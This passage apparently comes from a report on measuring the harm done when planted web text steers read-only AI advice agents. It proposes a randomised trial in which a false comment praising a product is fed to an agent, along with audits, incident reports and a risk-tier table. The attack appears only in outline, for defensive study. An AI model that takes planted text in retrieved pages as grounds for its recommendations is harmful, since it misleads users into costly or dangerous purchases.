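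Rare, severe losses can make up most of the total harm and still not appear in a trial. Suppose a planted supplement costs every buyer $20 and causes one buyer in 1,000 a medical problem costing $50,000. The average loss is $70, of which $50 comes from the rare cases. A trial with 400 buyers would have about a 67% chance of seeing no such case (0.999⁴⁰⁰). If it saw none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/400, or one in 133, by the statistical "rule of three". For medicines, doctors' knowledge of possible interactions is a better basis for estimating severe losses than a small trial.

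The formula also misses answers that shift towards the attacker's goal without recommending the product. The output shift score detects some of these answers, but not their effect on people. Researchers can measure that by comparing everyone whose agent received planted text with everyone in a clean group, whatever the agent recommended:

total effect = P(option chosen | poisoned) − P(option chosen | clean)

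They would make this comparison for every option, because an attacker may want people to avoid a competitor's product. It also replaces the separate rates for endorsement and uptake, so they don't have to multiply figures from different studies.

### A randomised trial

A trial could measure this total effect safely. Each participant would get $30 to spend on a household fan and would keep the fan and any change. All the fans would be safe, but they would differ in price, noise and warranty. After participants stated their priorities, software would randomly pick one of the fans that suited them poorly as the one to promote. It would assign them, also at random, to one of three groups:

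- Clean: an agent advises them, using a stored collection of web pages.
- Poisoned: the same agent uses the same pages, but one of them contains a false comment praising the promoted fan.
- No assistant: participants search the collection themselves, and half of them can come across the false comment.

Comparing the poisoned and clean groups would show the effect of the planted comment. The no-assistant group would show whether people are more vulnerable to the comment when they use the agent than when they search for themselves. It would also show how much the agent helps when nobody has planted anything, which matters because an agent can be worth using even if it sometimes misleads people.

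Let C be the average loss with a clean agent, P the loss with a poisoned agent and N the loss when people search clean pages themselves, all measured against each person's best option. The agent leaves people better off overall if planted text reaches less than this share of requests:

break-even share = (N − C) / (P − C)

If C is $2, N is $5 and P is $20, the break-even share is 3/18, or about 17%. The break-even share would be higher if planted text also misled people who searched for themselves.

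Using stored pages, as in Zhang and colleagues' simulation, would keep false claims off the live web. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment on health topics with 12 mock search results per topic, built from credible sources such as US health agencies and given fictitious links. A trial of planted text should also let people look for other evidence. In their policy studies, Akbulut and colleagues barred participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't discover the campaign groups were invented. A similar restriction in a trial of advice would prevent people from doing the checking that supposedly makes read-only agents safe.

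The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. For an average choice rate p and a difference d between two groups, a common rule of thumb is:

participants per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Detecting a rise from 20% to 26.8% would take about 620 people per group, while detecting a rise to 61.2% would take about 23. If the agent endorsed the promoted fan in 46.5% of poisoned runs, as in the supplement test, the 6.8-point rise would shrink to about 3.2 points across the group, and detecting it would take roughly 2,700 people per group. The researchers should therefore make sure the agent always receives the planted comment, and measure exposure separately.

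Jones and colleagues offer a model for consent: they told participants in advance that the study involved some deception and that they would receive a full explanation afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues explained their studies with a video and written instructions, followed by a compulsory comprehension quiz. In the fan trial, the researchers would tell participants which comment was false. They could then estimate the loss in money by asking for the smallest payment participants would accept to keep the promoted fan, before letting everyone swap their fan for free.

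People may be less careful with a $30 fan than with their health or savings, and those who have agreed to some deception may be more suspicious than usual. Repeating the trial with different products and in several countries would test how widely its results apply, but no ethical version can expose people to the worst losses.

### Audits and incident reports

A trial that always delivers the planted comment cannot show how often real agents encounter one. To measure this, an operator could audit its live product each month. Auditors would draw a random sample of recent questions, with users' permission and after removing personal details, then rerun them and save every page the agent retrieved. They would enter the same questions into an ordinary search engine on the same day to see whether the agent exposes people to more planted text than a search would.

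When auditors find a suspicious page, they can run the agent again with that page removed:

effect of the page = recommendation rate with the page − recommendation rate without it

Auditors would need to repeat both versions several times because answers vary by chance. This method measures endorsement on real pages without planting anything, but works only for pages they already suspect. A well-written fake review could pass as genuine, so an audit that finds nothing does not prove that the exposure rate is zero.

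Incident reports can reveal the rare, severe losses that trials and audits miss. A useful report would include the question, the answer, copies of the pages the agent retrieved, what the person did next and how much they lost. The operator has to save those pages when the agent answers, because any planted text may be gone by the time someone complains. Storing the pages with users' questions creates a privacy risk, so the operator could keep both for a limited period and release them only at the user's request.

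Reports alone cannot establish the rate of harm, because many victims never report a loss and the reports do not show how many other people received the same advice. But an operator that traces one report to a planted page can search its logs for other answers that used the page, then count and warn the users who received them.

### From the measure to a risk tier

Few operators will have all these measurements when they first rate an agent, but they can still ask four questions about the parts of the formula. The first is whether outsiders can write what the agent reads, which affects exposure and endorsement. The second is whether users can check the advice independently, which affects uptake. The third is how high the stakes are, which determines the loss. The fourth is how many queries the agent receives and how many of them a single page could affect, since reach depends on both.

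These questions suggest a rule for assigning agents to tiers. An agent belongs in the high tier if outsiders can write the sources it reads, its advice could cause a severe loss, and users have no easy way to check that advice. It belongs in the medium tier if a severe loss is possible but outsiders can't write its sources or users can check its advice independently. An agent whose advice can cause only small losses also belongs in the medium tier if outsiders can write its sources and one page could reach many users. All other agents belong in the low tier.

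| Read-only agent's advice | Outsiders can write sources | Severe loss possible | Independent check | One page can reach many users | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting times, from staff calendars | No | No | Yes | No | Low |
| Kettles, from the open web, for one small office | Yes | No | Partial | No | Low |
| Kettles, from the open web, for the public | Yes | No | Partial | Yes | Medium |
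| Supplements, from leaflets only pharmacists can edit | No | Yes | No | Yes | Medium |
| Supplier's bank details, from the open web, with a call to a known number before payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Medium |
| Supplements, from the open web, for the public | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | High |

An independent check should count only if people actually make it. A company that requires a phone call before every payment can count that call, but small print telling users to verify the answer is not enough. Sources count as closed only if the operator controls who can add to them.

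The tiers cover only harm from steered advice, so operators need to rate the risks of invented facts and leaked data separately.

The operator can adjust an agent's tier as measurements come in. If an audit found that people rejected nearly all of an agent's bad supplement advice before buying, the operator could move that agent from high to medium. An agent that advises one small office on kettles would move from low to medium if the company opened it to the public, even if its permissions stayed the same.
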